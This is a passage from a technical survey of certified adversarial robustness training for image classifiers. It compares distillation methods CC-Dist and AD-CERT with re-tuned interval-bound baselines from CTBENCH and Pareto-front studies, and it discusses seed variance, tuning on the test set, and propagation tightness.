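The distillation loss is zero only when the teacher's and student's outputs agree. Other versions of distillation compare the networks' internal activations instead. Distillation was originally meant to compress a large network into a small one, but *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) notes that a student with the same architecture can outperform its teacher. CC-Dist and AD-CERT both use CNN7 for teacher and student.

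A student does not reliably inherit its teacher's robustness. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) trained students on clean CIFAR-10 images only. One teacher had 44.46% adversarial accuracy, and a student with the same architecture reached 40.13%. A larger teacher had 56.61%, but its much smaller student reached only 21.69%. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) also concludes that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness. To improve transfer, Goldblum and colleagues gave the student an attacked image and trained it to match the teacher's output on the clean one. With the first teacher, this raised a small student's adversarial accuracy from 38.21% to 50.22%, above the teacher's 44.46%.

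### CC-Dist: matching the teacher's features

Alessandro De Palma introduces CC-Dist in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. It adds a teacher to CC-IBP, the loss that mixes the margins under attack with interval bounds on the margins. The teacher's contribution comes through its features, the 512 values that enter CNN7's last layer. For each training image, CC-Dist works as follows:

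1. An attack on the student finds a point in the ball, and the student's features at that point are recorded as h_adv.
2. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper limit for each of the student's features over the whole ball.
3. Each limit moves towards the attacked value and becomes (1 − α) · h_adv + α · limit, with the same α as in CC-IBP.
4. The penalty for each feature is the squared distance from the teacher's value on the clean image to the farther of the two limits.
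5. The sum of these penalties, times a weight β, is added to the CC-IBP loss.

Suppose the teacher's value for a feature is 1, the student's value under attack is 0.8, and the student's interval is [0, 2]. With α = 0.01, the interval shrinks to [0.792, 0.812] and the penalty is 0.208², or 0.043. With α = 0.5, the interval shrinks to [0.4, 1.4] and the penalty is 0.6², or 0.36. A small α therefore mainly trains the student to match the teacher under attack, while a large α also trains it to have narrow intervals.

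De Palma trained six networks with CC-Dist and six with the same code but no teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 41.31% to 43.86% and certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%. CC-Dist also improved both clean and certified accuracy on downscaled ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point, but the change in certified accuracy was well within the variation between runs. Adding similar teacher terms to SABR and MTL-IBP raised their clean accuracy by 1.8 points at 2/255.

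Training the teacher adds 37 minutes to a CIFAR-10 run of four and a half hours, but on Tiny ImageNet the total training time grows by almost 70%. Verification also takes longer, an estimated 30 hours instead of 20 at 2/255.

De Palma then changed one part of the method at a time, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

| Version of CC-Dist | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.55% | 64.60% |
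| Student's features taken from the clean image | 81.52% | 64.50% |
| Teacher's features taken from the attacked image | 81.39% | 64.15% |
| Matching outputs instead of features | 80.61% | 63.65% |
| No teacher (CC-IBP) | 79.51% | 63.50% |
| Matching features one layer earlier | 80.84% | 63.11% |
| Teacher with ordinary training | 81.48% | 62.52% |

Each row reports a single network, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. In the last row, which is the most informative, an ordinary teacher improves clean accuracy as much as a robust one does, but leaves certified accuracy a point lower than with no teacher.

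### AD-CERT: matching the teacher's probabilities

AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma present in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, has a simpler loss:

(1 − α) · KL( p_T(x) ‖ p_S(x_adv) ) + α · L_int

Here x is the clean image, x_adv is the point found by an attack on the student, and L_int is the ordinary interval loss with the correct label. This is MTL-IBP with its attack loss replaced by the distillation term of Goldblum and colleagues. That term is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT does not meet the definition of an expressive loss, although α plays the same role.

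Soft targets change what the attack term asks for. With a hard label, the two-class loss log(1 + exp(−m)) is above zero for every finite margin m, so training always gains by pushing the margin higher. With soft targets, the gradient for the score of class i is p_S,i − p_T,i, which vanishes when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. At that point the margin between classes i and j is

log(p_T,i / p_T,j)

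If the teacher gives the correct class 90% and its rival 10%, the target margin is log 9, or about 2.2, and the loss pushes the student's margin toward it. The interval term still uses a hard label, but the combined target stays finite. If the interval bounds were exact, the student's best probability for the correct class would be (1 − α) · 0.9 + α, which is 0.901 for α = 0.01 and 0.95 for α = 0.5.

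Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother. It may also reduce a conflict between the attack and interval terms. For example, if an image has a margin of 3 under attack and an interval bound of −2, doubling the last layer's weights and biases changes these to 6 and −4. With hard labels, this lowers the attack loss from 0.049 to 0.002 but raises the interval loss from 2.1 to 4.0. With a target of 2.2, the doubling would not lower the attack loss, because the margin is already above the target.

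The evidence that soft targets help is thin. The natural comparison is MTL-IBP, which differs only in using hard labels. Over three runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP 35.05%, with nearly equal clean accuracy. That 0.73-point gap is smaller than the 0.90-point spread in MTL-IBP's results. In a single-run comparison, an adversarially trained teacher gave 35.85% and an ordinarily trained one 35.37%.

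Distillation would also lose much of its benefit with a very confident teacher. If the teacher gives the correct class 99.9% probability, the target margin is 6.9 and the soft target is almost a hard label. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) reports a related problem in distillation without certificates. A teacher with 73.71% adversarial accuracy produced a student with 44.07%, while a teacher with 56.94% produced one with 52.21%. Lee and Chung link the failures to teachers that remain nearly certain on images that fool the student. De Palma also tried a teacher with a different architecture on Tiny ImageNet. It was 3.7 points more accurate than the CNN7 teacher on clean images, but its student had lower clean and certified accuracy.

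Melis and colleagues tested the distillation term using "attacked features", a version of CC-Dist without the interval terms. They measured adversarial accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks.

| What the student matches | Clean, 2/255 | Adversarial, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Adversarial, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Teacher) | 88.67% | 72.41% | 78.95% | 42.48% |
| Probabilities on clean images | 89.89% | 30.72% | 81.32% | 0.52% |
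| Probabilities on attacked images | 88.64% | 73.62% | 77.08% | 41.64% |
| Attacked features | 89.52% | 73.55% | 78.95% | 37.49% |

Matching the teacher only on clean images lowers adversarial accuracy by more than 41 points at both radii, even though teacher and student have the same architecture. This is consistent with De Palma's finding that clean features work nearly as well in CC-Dist, because the CC-IBP loss in CC-Dist also trains the student on attacked images. In AD-CERT, only the distillation term uses an attack.

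The interval weight α behaves much as it does in MTL-IBP. When Melis and colleagues lowered it from 0.05 to 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet, clean and adversarial accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. They chose 0.005 for Tiny ImageNet, 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. De Palma saw a similar peak in certified accuracy at 2/255 when raising the weight on CC-Dist's teacher term.

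### Why the two papers disagree

Melis and colleagues also retrained CC-Dist in their own code, which they built on Mao and colleagues' benchmark library. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | AD-CERT | CC-Dist, De Palma's result | CC-Dist, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21%, 65.08% | 81.55%, 64.60% | 81.04%, 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69%, 35.84% | 55.13%, 35.52% | 54.32%, 34.55% |
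| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06%, 28.19% | 43.78%, 27.88% | 43.79%, 23.57% |

In each paper's own results, AD-CERT leads by 0.3 to 0.5 points in certified accuracy, and CC-Dist leads by 1.4 to 3.7 points in clean accuracy. Whether either clearly beats older methods depends on how well the older methods are tuned. In the retrained comparison, CC-Dist falls more than five points behind in certified accuracy at 2/255.

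The retrained network is only slightly easier to attack, with an adversarial accuracy of 69.97% at 2/255, compared with 70.71% for De Palma's. However, the share of images that resist attack but lack a proof grew from 6% to 10%, and on Tiny ImageNet it grew from 4% to 9%. Melis and colleagues suggest that CC-Dist may regularise the network too much, but the retrained networks look more like ones regularised too little, because too much regularisation normally lowers clean accuracy and makes proofs easier.

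Melis and colleagues name the teacher as the main remaining difference between their setup and De Palma's. De Palma trained several candidates, mostly for 30 epochs, and kept the one that produced the best CC-Dist student. At 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, Melis and colleagues instead used ready-made teachers from the benchmark library. When they compared four teachers at 8/255, certified accuracy ranged from 33.75% to 34.81% for CC-Dist and from 35.21% to 35.84% for AD-CERT, so CC-Dist is somewhat more sensitive to the choice of teacher. But the teacher is unlikely to explain the whole drop at 2/255. In De Palma's code, even a teacher with no adversarial training gave 62.52%, although that test used a lower weight on the teacher term and the best of several such teachers.

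Tuning may explain some of the remaining gap. Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT. The interval weight and the penalty on large weights match De Palma's, but on Tiny ImageNet their attack searched out to twice the perturbation radius, while De Palma's did not go beyond the perturbation radius. A wider attack shifts the balance away from provability. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

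The code also differs: De Palma computes the batch normalisation averages mostly from attacked images, whereas Melis and colleagues follow the benchmark library. This could matter more for CC-Dist, which compares raw feature values that depend directly on those averages. The verifiers differ too. De Palma's tests allow up to 600 seconds per image, and the others allow 400 seconds of branch and bound. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time at 2/255, so how much each one contributes is unknown.

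De Palma's own test, in which matching outputs did worse than matching features, is also inconclusive. The test kept CC-IBP's hard labels and added a term that compared the teacher's margins with CC-IBP's mixture of attacked and interval margins, at a temperature of 20. AD-CERT instead replaces the hard label in the attack term and doesn't apply the teacher to the interval bounds.

### The price of provability

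Because teacher and student share an architecture, comparing them shows fairly directly how much performance is lost in making robustness provable. The table shows AD-CERT's teachers and students.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Clean, teacher | Clean, student | Adversarial, teacher | Adversarial, student | Certified, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
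| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

Melis and colleagues estimated the teachers' certified accuracy at about zero, but they used only ten images per setting. De Palma's teachers provide a better check because each was tested on 500 images. On CIFAR-10, the verifier certified 1.2% of the images at 2/255 and none at 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet it certified 17.4%, so the estimate of about zero is least reliable there.

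On CIFAR-10, the student gains certificates but loses 9.5 points of clean accuracy relative to its teacher at 2/255 and 19.9 at 8/255. Most of the loss at 8/255 comes from images that a model classifies correctly only when they are not attacked. Their share of the test set fell from 31.6% for the teacher to 17.0% for the student, while adversarial accuracy fell by only 5.3 points. The loss also depends on the method. At 2/255, De Palma's CC-Dist student lost 6.7 points of clean accuracy relative to its own teacher, with almost the same certified accuracy as AD-CERT.

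## Fair re-tests of the methods and the measured cost in clean accuracy

Most of the scores so far come from the papers that introduced each method. Those papers usually took the scores of competing methods from earlier publications, although verifiers and time limits differed, and few tuned their settings systematically. Two groups have since retrained the main interval-based methods under common rules. The newer methods keep most of their lead over plain IBP at small radii, but almost none of their lead in certified accuracy at large radii.

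### One codebase and one verifier

Mao and colleagues built the CTBENCH benchmark to remove these differences. They train CNN7 with six methods in one codebase and certify every network with the same verifier, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. They also correct two faults in batch normalisation by computing the clean and verified losses with the same batch averages and by taking those averages over the whole batch. To save memory, some older code split each batch into pieces and normalised each piece with its own averages, which loses the benefit of a large batch.

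Networks trained with the published settings often overfitted, so Mao and colleagues also retuned every method. For plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy ranged from 54.11% to 55.99% when only the penalty on large weights changed. IBP's published certified accuracy on MNIST at 0.3 was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in the new code, and tuning raised this to 93.80%, so nearly all of the gain came from tuning.

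The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27%, – | 91.27%, – | 47.96%, – |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67%, about 0 | 78.71%, about 0 | 46.78%, about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49%, 55.99% | 48.51%, 35.28% | 26.77%, 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60%, 57.11% | 48.25%, 32.59% | 28.44%, 22.14% |
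| SABR | 77.86%, 63.61% | 52.71%, 35.34% | 30.58%, 20.96% |
| TAPS | 74.44%, 61.27% | 49.96%, 35.25% | 28.64%, 21.58% |
| STAPS | 77.05%, 64.21% | 51.49%, 35.11% | 30.63%, 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82%, 64.41% | 54.28%, 35.41% | 35.97%, 27.73% |

In the published results, the best of the newer methods led IBP in certified accuracy by 10.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and by 8.2 points on Tiny ImageNet. In CTBENCH, these leads are 8.4 and 7.9 points. At large radii, the leads shrank from 0.47 to 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and from 0.52 to 0.15 points on MNIST at 0.3. MTL-IBP is still almost six points ahead of IBP in clean accuracy at 8/255.

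Mao and colleagues also trained each network with three random seeds. At 8/255, the average certified accuracy of every method except CROWN-IBP lies between 34.89% and 35.32%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points. STAPS has the highest average, although it came last among these five methods in the single run shown above. The averages for SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP are about 0.2 points below the published scores, partly because the published scores are the best of three runs. The benchmark's improvement on the literature therefore does not extend to this setting.

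The choice of verifier makes little difference. When Mao and colleagues ran a second branch-and-bound verifier on CIFAR-10, its results differed from the first verifier's on 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and on nine at 8/255.

### The same images defeat every method

The six methods also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of the six networks could be certified as robust on each CIFAR-10 test image, and compared the counts with those expected if the networks failed independently.

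| Radius | Certified by none | Expected | Certified by all six | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 4,311 | 507 |
| 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,268 | 18 |

They suggest that each image has an intrinsic difficulty and that training might improve if it began with the easier ones. Different architectures also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at perturbation radius 0.3, CNN7 trained with IBP failed to certify 620 images and the smaller CNN5 failed on 771. They shared 526 of these failures, compared with about 48 expected if the failures were independent.

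Independence is a weak baseline for this overlap, however, because an image that a network misclassifies without any attack also counts as uncertified. At 8/255, each of the six networks misclassifies between 46% and 52% of the clean images, so much of the overlap may consist of images that are hard to recognise. The networks also differ more than they appear to in the table. At 2/255, 76.5% of the images are certified by at least one network, 12 percentage points more than the best single network certifies, but collecting all of these certificates would require knowing which network to trust on each image.

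### Comparing whole trade-offs

CTBENCH reports one network for each method and setting. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy and treated clean accuracy as secondary, whereas De Palma and colleagues had tuned for the sum of the two, so even careful papers were comparing networks chosen for different purposes. At 2/255, Mao and colleagues' tuning raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy from the published 63.24% to 64.41%, while its clean accuracy fell from 80.11% to 78.82%. Which of these networks is better depends on how much a user values clean accuracy.

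Kaulen and colleagues compare Pareto fronts instead. One network dominates another if it is at least as good in both clean and certified accuracy and better in one. A method's Pareto front is the set of its networks that none of its other networks dominate, so any gain in clean accuracy along the front means a loss in certified accuracy.

Kaulen and colleagues searched for the fronts of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, varying 12 to 14 settings at once, including the learning rate, warm-up length, training radius and loss weights. Each search starts with ten random combinations of settings. It then fits a statistical model that predicts clean and certified accuracy from the settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. On a plot of clean against certified accuracy, the networks found so far dominate an area, and the search next tries the settings predicted to enlarge this area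 most. It refits the model after every network and stops after 100. They ran three such searches for each method and radius and merged the results, so every front draws on 300 trained networks.

Branch and bound on all 300 would have taken too long. The search therefore estimated certified accuracy with interval and linear bounds, and only networks on the resulting front went through complete verification. This shortcut is least reliable at 2/255, where branch and bound improves most on those bounds. Among the ten MTL-IBP networks on that front, the rank correlation between the quick estimate and the final score was 0.33, so the search may have missed some better networks. At 8/255, the correlation was at least 0.83 for every method.

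The table shows three networks from each front, again with clean accuracy first. MTL-IBP's front on Tiny ImageNet has only two networks.

| Setting and method | Cleanest network | Middle of the front | Most certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: IBP | 75.26%, 54.29% | 71.40%, 55.54% | 69.18%, 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 79.49%, 54.13% | 77.69%, 57.11% | 76.33%, 60.94% |
| SABR | 83.10%, 60.03% | 81.96%, 64.11% | 79.90%, 64.49% |
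| MTL-IBP | 81.54%, 62.82% | 79.87%, 64.54% | 79.10%, 64.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: IBP | 62.20%, 28.33% | 56.87%, 32.83% | 50.98%, 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 61.43%, 28.72% | 55.11%, 33.77% | 49.73%, 34.78% |
| SABR | 59.12%, 28.68% | 58.12%, 31.55% | 54.93%, 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 58.82%, 32.55% | 55.03%, 34.72% | 51.87%, 35.74% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: IBP | 34.24%, 20.79% | 32.12%, 21.60% | 31.92%, 21.82% |
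| CROWN-IBP | 32.38%, 20.71% | 31.21%, 20.96% | 30.82%, 22.20% |
| SABR | 42.27%, 23.13% | 42.10%, 27.42% | 40.61%, 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 39.80%, 30.45% | – | 39.75%, 30.67% |

Networks on these fronts dominate nearly all the published networks, including those in CTBENCH. The gains seem to come from tuning, because when Kaulen and colleagues retrained IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP in their own code with the published settings, clean accuracy came within a percentage point of the published figures.

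### Small radii and large radii

At the two small radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the joint front of all four methods. Kaulen and colleagues call them complementary, with SABR better at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. The evidence for this is strong on Tiny ImageNet, where MTL-IBP certifies up to 1.8 points more and SABR reaches a clean accuracy 2.5 points higher. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP leads in certified accuracy by only 0.12 points, well below the half-point that Kaulen and colleagues require to call a difference significant. SABR's middle network also beats MTL-IBP's network with the highest clean accuracy on both scores. In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP had beaten SABR on both scores at this radius, so better tuning reversed the order.

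CROWN-IBP improved even more. At 2/255, its network with the highest certified accuracy beats CTBENCH's by 8.7 points in clean accuracy and 3.8 points in certified accuracy. Part of this gain may come from leaving out loss fusion, which CTBENCH used to speed up CROWN-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10 after finding that this generally worked better. In the best settings, the final weight on the linear bound was between 0.87 and 1 at 2/255 but below 0.06 at 8/255, which fits the earlier evidence that linear bounds help mainly at small radii.

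Both older methods did best when the clean loss kept some weight until the end of training, a practice many later papers had abandoned. For IBP on Tiny ImageNet, that weight was about 87% or more. For MTL-IBP, the search yielded much lower weights on the interval loss than CTBENCH had used (0.001 to 0.002 instead of 0.01 at 2/255). A training radius up to 17% larger than the one to be certified compensated for the lower weights.

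At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the joint front. IBP and CROWN-IBP are strongest at high clean accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy, but the differences are modest. The four methods' highest certified accuracies are within one point of each other, and MTL-IBP's 35.74% is only 0.4 points above plain IBP's 35.35%. MTL-IBP's advantage in clean accuracy is also smaller than in CTBENCH, which reported almost six points at nearly equal certified accuracy. On the new fronts, an MTL-IBP network with 54.18% clean and 35.27% certified accuracy has 1.6 points more clean accuracy than an IBP network with 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy.

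Kaulen and colleagues conclude that interval-based training has stalled at larger radii. Shi and colleagues' best IBP run had already certified 34.97% at 8/255 in 2021, so five years of new losses and better tuning have added less than a percentage point. The limit seems specific to interval training on ReLU networks, since SortNet, a different architecture that limits how fast its scores can change, certifies 40.39% with a clean accuracy of 54.84%. The methods have also converged on MNIST at 0.3, where tuned IBP reaches 94.00% certified accuracy, slightly more than any result in CTBENCH.

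### Tuning on the test set

Methods are usually tuned on the test images, which inflates the results because some settings do well on those particular images by luck. Kaulen and colleagues did this too in their main study so that their scores would be comparable. To measure the effect, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, and used the test images only for the final evaluation.

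At 2/255, tuning on the test set gave a better front for all four methods, and at 8/255 it did so almost everywhere. They conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated how well these networks perform on new images. If the networks in the repeated searches trained only on the remaining 40,000 images, the smaller training set would explain part of the difference. The overestimate affects every method, so it casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the ranking. It also affects the new fronts, because they consist of the best of 300 networks, selected using the test images.

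Verification takes up much of the computing time. At 2/255, the 300 training runs for MTL-IBP took 237 hours on one high-end graphics processor, while verifying the ten networks on its front took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut verification time to 208 hours for MTL-IBP, and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. Certified accuracy was somewhat lower with the shorter limit, but the networks on the front were mostly the same. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend short limits for comparing settings and long ones only for final scores. They also argue that the field should aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than extend the time limit to gain a few more certificates.

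Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, released 145 networks from the verified fronts, so other researchers can test them without repeating the search.

### How much depends on the random seed

Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so two runs with identical settings produce different networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much this affects certification. They trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed, stopping each run once test accuracy reached 99.4%. For each network, they tried to certify the first 100 test images, allowing five minutes per proof. They did the same for networks trained to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars.

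The MNIST networks had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. But the share of images certified at ℓ∞ radius 0.007 varied widely, averaging 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks. On the Mars images, the standard deviation of this share ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

Le and Cao compare this spread with the largest improvement reported in each of 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The improvements range from 2.0 to 9.9 points, including 9.85 in Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP paper, 7.26 in the SABR paper, 6.5 for COLT and 4.4 in Salman and colleagues' paper. All 11 are smaller than the largest standard deviation on either dataset, and Le and Cao call such results unconvincing.

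That conclusion is too strong for certified training, because Le and Cao's ten networks had only ordinary training. Nothing in ordinary training controls how loose the bounds are, so how much a verifier can prove about such networks is largely accidental. Le and Cao also chose radii at which certified accuracy drops steeply, where small differences between networks have the largest effect. Their MNIST radii are less than a tenth of the usual 0.1. The training runs may also have differed in length, because they stopped at a fixed accuracy.

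The spread between seeds is far smaller with certified training. In CTBENCH's three-seed runs, the standard deviation of certified accuracy never exceeds 0.7 points, and for SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it is 0.22. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the networks on their fronts with three seeds, the largest standard deviation was about 0.5 points. This variation is too small to explain an improvement of seven points, but it could explain improvements of less than a point. Those include most of the differences between methods at 8/255 and on MNIST, and the differences between SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP at 2/255, whose averages lie between 63.6% and 64.0%.

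Reporting the best of three runs makes this worse. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. At 8/255, that would add 0.15 to 0.5 points, about the size of the gaps between methods. Three runs are also too few to measure the spread. For MTL-IBP at 8/255, Mao and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.18 points, while *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports 0.90 for the same method in the same library.

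Le and Cao also tested whether seeds that produced high scores on some images did so on others. They split the 100 images into halves and correlated the networks' scores on the two. On MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.97, so some networks were easier to certify than others. On the Mars images, it was as low as 0.31, although with only 50 images in each half, chance can hide differences of a few points between networks.

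### AD-CERT and CC-Dist against the new fronts

AD-CERT, which adds an adversarially trained teacher to interval training, appeared in June 2026 with the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in all five standard settings. Most of the baselines in its main table come from CTBENCH, and comparing AD-CERT with the re-tuned fronts gives a different result.

On Tiny ImageNet, the claim no longer holds. AD-CERT has 40.06% clean and 28.19% certified accuracy, and the SABR network with the highest certified accuracy beats it on both, with 40.61% and 28.86%. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT's, and its clean accuracy is almost the same. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 93.98% is nearly the same as tuned IBP's 94.00%, but its clean accuracy is 0.3 points higher.

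AD-CERT holds up better on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, its lead over MTL-IBP in certified accuracy falls from 0.67 points in CTBENCH to 0.47, which is within the half-point margin for noise. SABR's middle network has one point less certified accuracy than AD-CERT but 2.8 points more clean accuracy. At 8/255, AD-CERT reaches 53.69% clean accuracy and 35.84% certified accuracy, which are 1.8 and 0.1 points higher than the scores of the MTL-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy.

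De Palma's CC-Dist, which uses a similar teacher but matches the teacher's internal features, does better against the fronts than AD-CERT. Its published Tiny ImageNet result, 43.78% clean and 27.88% certified accuracy, beats SABR's middle network on both scores. At 8/255, its 55.13% clean and 35.52% certified accuracy beat MTL-IBP's middle network and the SABR network with the highest certified accuracy. However, these results depend on De Palma's own code and teachers, since CC-Dist did much worse when Melis and colleagues retrained it.

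These comparisons are all unfair to the distillation methods. Melis and colleagues tuned AD-CERT lightly and by hand because complete verification takes so long, and they allowed branch and bound 400 seconds per image. By contrast, each front had 300 trials, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and 300 seconds on MNIST. Both distillation methods might well improve with the same search.

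### What provability costs in clean accuracy

With the re-tests, we can estimate how much clean accuracy certified training loses, with less distortion from poor tuning. The next table uses CTBENCH's networks for ordinary and adversarial training. For certified training, it uses a network from the re-tuned fronts, or from CTBENCH for MNIST at 0.1, with high certified accuracy and relatively good clean accuracy.

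| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial | Clean, certified training | Certified accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.47% | 99.16% | 98.52% | TAPS |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 98.66% | 93.73% | MTL-IBP |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 81.96% | 64.11% | SABR |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 54.18% | 35.27% | MTL-IBP |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 40.61% | 28.86% | SABR |

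On MNIST, certified training lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. On CIFAR-10, it lowers it by 9.3 points at radius 2/255 and 37.1 points at 8/255. Adversarial training on the same architecture loses 2.6 and 12.6 points, so making the robustness provable accounts for roughly two thirds of the loss at both radii. On Tiny ImageNet, the total loss is 7.4 points, which is more than a seventh of an ordinary network's accuracy.

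The fronts also show how much clean accuracy a user could regain by giving up certified accuracy. At 2/255, moving from SABR's most certified network to its middle one gains 2.1 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.4 points of certified accuracy. Gaining another 1.1 points means losing 4.1 more points of certified accuracy, so there is little reason to go further. At 8/255, the trade-off is steadier. Along IBP's front, the first 5.9 points of clean accuracy come with a loss of 2.5 points of certified accuracy, and the next 5.3 with a loss of 4.5. Even the network with the highest clean accuracy on that front classifies 62.20% of clean images correctly, 29 points below an ordinary network.

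Certified training also gives up some resistance to attacks. At 2/255, adversarial training withstood attacks on 72.41% of images and MTL-IBP on 67.69%. At 8/255, SABR withstood attacks on 36.11% of images in CTBENCH, while a network that Melis and colleagues trained with PGD withstood them on 42.55%, with a clean accuracy of 76.14%. CTBENCH's own adversarially trained network withstood attacks on only 35.93% of images, but it was a weak baseline. Melis and colleagues used the same architecture, but trained it for 30 epochs instead of 240, with a different optimiser and learning-rate schedule.

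## How interval-trained networks change inside and fare at larger size

Certified training lowers clean accuracy considerably on CIFAR-10, especially at radius 8/255. A larger network might recover some of this loss. At 2/255, plain IBP certifies 45% of images with CNN5, which has 281,000 weights, and 56% with CNN7, which has 17 million. Beyond CNN7, wider layers add roughly a point of certified accuracy at most, and extra layers seem to do harm. This is probably because interval bounds get looser as a network grows, so training has to constrain the weights more to tighten the bounds.

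### Propagation tightness

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure how loose the bounds are with a ratio they call propagation tightness:

tightness = width of the smallest box containing all true outputs / width of the interval box

Interval arithmetic is exact when the tightness is 1 and almost useless when it is near 0. In the two-input network that interval arithmetic failed to certify, the actual margin runs from 0.5 to 2.5, while the interval bounds run from −0.5 to 3.5, so the tightness is 2/4 = 0.5. The equivalent network 2·ReLU(x₂ + 0.5) + 0.5 has a tightness of 1. Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant scales both boxes equally, so the tightness stays the same.

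For a network without ReLUs, both widths have simple formulas. With two layers, weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and input radii r, they are

optimal radius = |W₂W₁| r
interval radius = |W₂| |W₁| r

Each entry of W₂W₁ adds up the paths from one input to one output, one through each hidden neuron. Paths with opposite signs cancel in the first formula but not in the second. Intervals are therefore exact for every input box only if all the paths between any input and output have the same sign.

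This is a severe restriction. Mao and colleagues show that if no weight is zero, any two outputs must respond either in the same direction to every input or in opposite directions to every input. For example, if brightening one pixel raises the scores of both "cat" and "dog", brightening another pixel cannot raise one score and lower the other. In a network with ten inputs and ten outputs, one can choose the direction of the response freely for only 19 of the 100 input–output pairs. A real network has more freedom because some weights can be zero and different images switch on different neurons. Still, the result shows why making the intervals tight makes it harder to fit the data.

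A ReLU network is linear for changes to an image that are small enough that no neuron switches on or off. Mao and colleagues therefore delete the neurons that are off and apply the same formulas to the rest. On a small MNIST network, the resulting estimate was within 0.5% of the exact tightness for radii up to 0.05, and within 2.2% at 0.1.

### Why depth hurts more than width

Before training, the weights are random, so the contributions of paths through the n hidden neurons mostly cancel in the true output, but interval bounds add up their sizes without cancellation. For two linear layers, Mao and colleagues calculate an average tightness of about √(π/(2n)), which is 0.056 for n = 500. ReLUs raise this by a factor of about √2 because half of the neurons are off, leaving fewer paths to cancel. Making the hidden layer four times as wide halves the tightness.

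Depth reduces tightness far more because the loss compounds. If every hidden layer has at least 500 neurons, the average tightness of a six-layer linear network is at most 0.056³, or less than 0.0002. The small initial weights that Shi and colleagues introduced keep the intervals from growing in absolute terms, but they don't improve tightness because they shrink the true range of outputs by the same factor.

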